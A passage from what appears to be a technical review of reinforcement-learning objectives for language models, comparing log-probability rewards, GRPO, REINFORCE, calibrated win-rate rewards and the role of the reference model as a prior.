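| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

The fourth column shows the effect of a limited number of samples. The exact objective has the expansion

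log p = −[ (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … ]

where (1−p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. REINFORCE corresponds to the first term. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* draws N samples, adds up the gradients of the successful ones and divides by the number of successes, where REINFORCE divides by N. The paper proves that this estimates the gradient of the first N terms without bias. Taking more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. As *ANCORA* (2026) notes in applying the method to problems that a model sets itself, one success in eight attempts gets eight times the weight it has under REINFORCE.

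The experiments measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On image classification, where exact training on log p is possible, the new method came close to the results of exact training given enough samples, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting point. On a million mazes, the new method did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, did with 128. On a small fixed set of school mathematics problems, it learned more slowly than GRPO at first, but overtook it after about 30 passes through the data and reached a higher peak.

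The researchers also trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. The method matched or beat GRPO on single attempts, and on repeated attempts it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons. When a perfect verifier picked out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the method to reach the same coverage.

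Davis and Recht doubt that the logarithm has any special status. If a network is flexible enough to solve every prompt, all these objectives have the same maximum. They also argue that log p is not a natural maximum-likelihood objective when a prompt has several correct answers, because there is no single observed answer to fit. One could instead fit the event "the response is correct", whose probability is well defined however many answers qualify. But nobody has observed that event, just as Alice has not observed that she met Bob, so calling log p a likelihood expresses the aim that the response be correct.

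The experimental results support giving hard prompts more weight, whether or not one thinks of training as inference, but they depend on reliable verifiers. As the previous section showed, about half of a verifier's passes can be false on very hard problems. If 2 per cent of responses to such a problem pass, the exact objective multiplies its gradient by 50, including the part from false passes.

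### The chance of beating a reference response

When no verifier exists, a developer can build a reward that is a probability by construction. Balashankar and colleagues define the calibrated reward C(x,y) as the probability that response y scores higher than a fresh response from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. They estimate it by comparing y's score with the scores of other samples for the same prompt.

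Apart from the treatment of ties, this is the quantile reward described earlier. It removes the unknown offset and scale, because any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves C unchanged.

Using the calibrated reward C directly maximises the win rate against the reference model minus the KL penalty. Using log C at β = 1 instead conditions the reference model on beating one reference response. This gives the same distribution as choosing the better of two samples, which wins two-thirds of the time. Smaller values of β correspond to choosing the best of more samples, because C^(N−1) is the probability of beating N−1 independent responses. Counting C repeatedly is legitimate here because each comparison uses a new sample.

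However, the event is only a win according to the reward model. To estimate correctness, a developer needs the probability that a verifier accepts a response with a given score. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines this probability as a function of the score. When the score is the only evidence, the logarithm of this probability is the right reward for conditioning on acceptance.

Balashankar and colleagues designed the calibrated reward for models whose outputs go through a further selection step, as when a user sees only the best of N responses or an attacker tries N times and keeps the most harmful one. They prove that for any such procedure, maximising the final win rate minus a KL penalty still leads to a tilted distribution, but with a transformed reward. Under mild conditions, the transformed reward for a response y is the rate at which the final win rate changes as the model's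 probability of y increases.

A reward designed for best-of-N sampling is useful but hard to read as evidence about a single response y, because it depends on what else the model writes. If the model already produces many excellent responses, another one does little to improve the best of N. On tests of helpfulness, summarisation and harmlessness, rewards designed for procedures like this improved final win rates by up to 3–8 per cent over other methods.

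### Whether the reference model is a prior

Bayes' rule also needs a prior, and π0 is an odd candidate. It measures how often the reference model writes a response, which depends on how common such text was in its training data, rather than how likely the response is to be the best. In the earlier example, the stock answer has a prior of 0.90 because the model usually writes it, which doesn't require anyone to believe it is probably the best of the three.

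Using π0 as the prior is right for inferring which response the model wrote, given that a reader accepted it. But using it to decide which response a user should receive treats a response's probability under π0 as evidence of its quality.

*Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a base model that gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Tilting the model by these values at β = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to only 0.23. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69 and increases the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69.

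They then find that, if all rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best reward for the user gives B to every response whose value to the user exceeds a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the resulting model's average value, because giving a response more weight raises the average only if its value is above the average.

They tested a smoothed version of this rule by using it to steer two 8-billion-parameter language models during generation. The average reward was higher than with the original reward in every setting they reported, for example 2.04 instead of 1.87 and 3.29 instead of 2.97. GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as those from the original reward in 67 per cent of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50 per cent.

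If rewards are read as log-likelihoods, the exaggerated ones overstate the evidence to overcome a prior that the developer does not accept. Changing the prior would be more direct. If the two political answers start with equal probabilities, the original rewards give the neutral one a probability of 73 per cent. Keeping the original prior π0 and widening the reward gap from 1 to 1 + log 9 ≈ 3.2 gives the same probability.

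A developer cannot simply replace π0 with a uniform distribution over all text, because almost every string of tokens is gibberish, and a reward model trained on ordinary responses may score gibberish unpredictably. Çağatan and Akgün's failed runs with a uniform reference illustrate the risk. The reference model's probabilities are good evidence of which texts are coherent, but much weaker evidence of which coherent answer is right.
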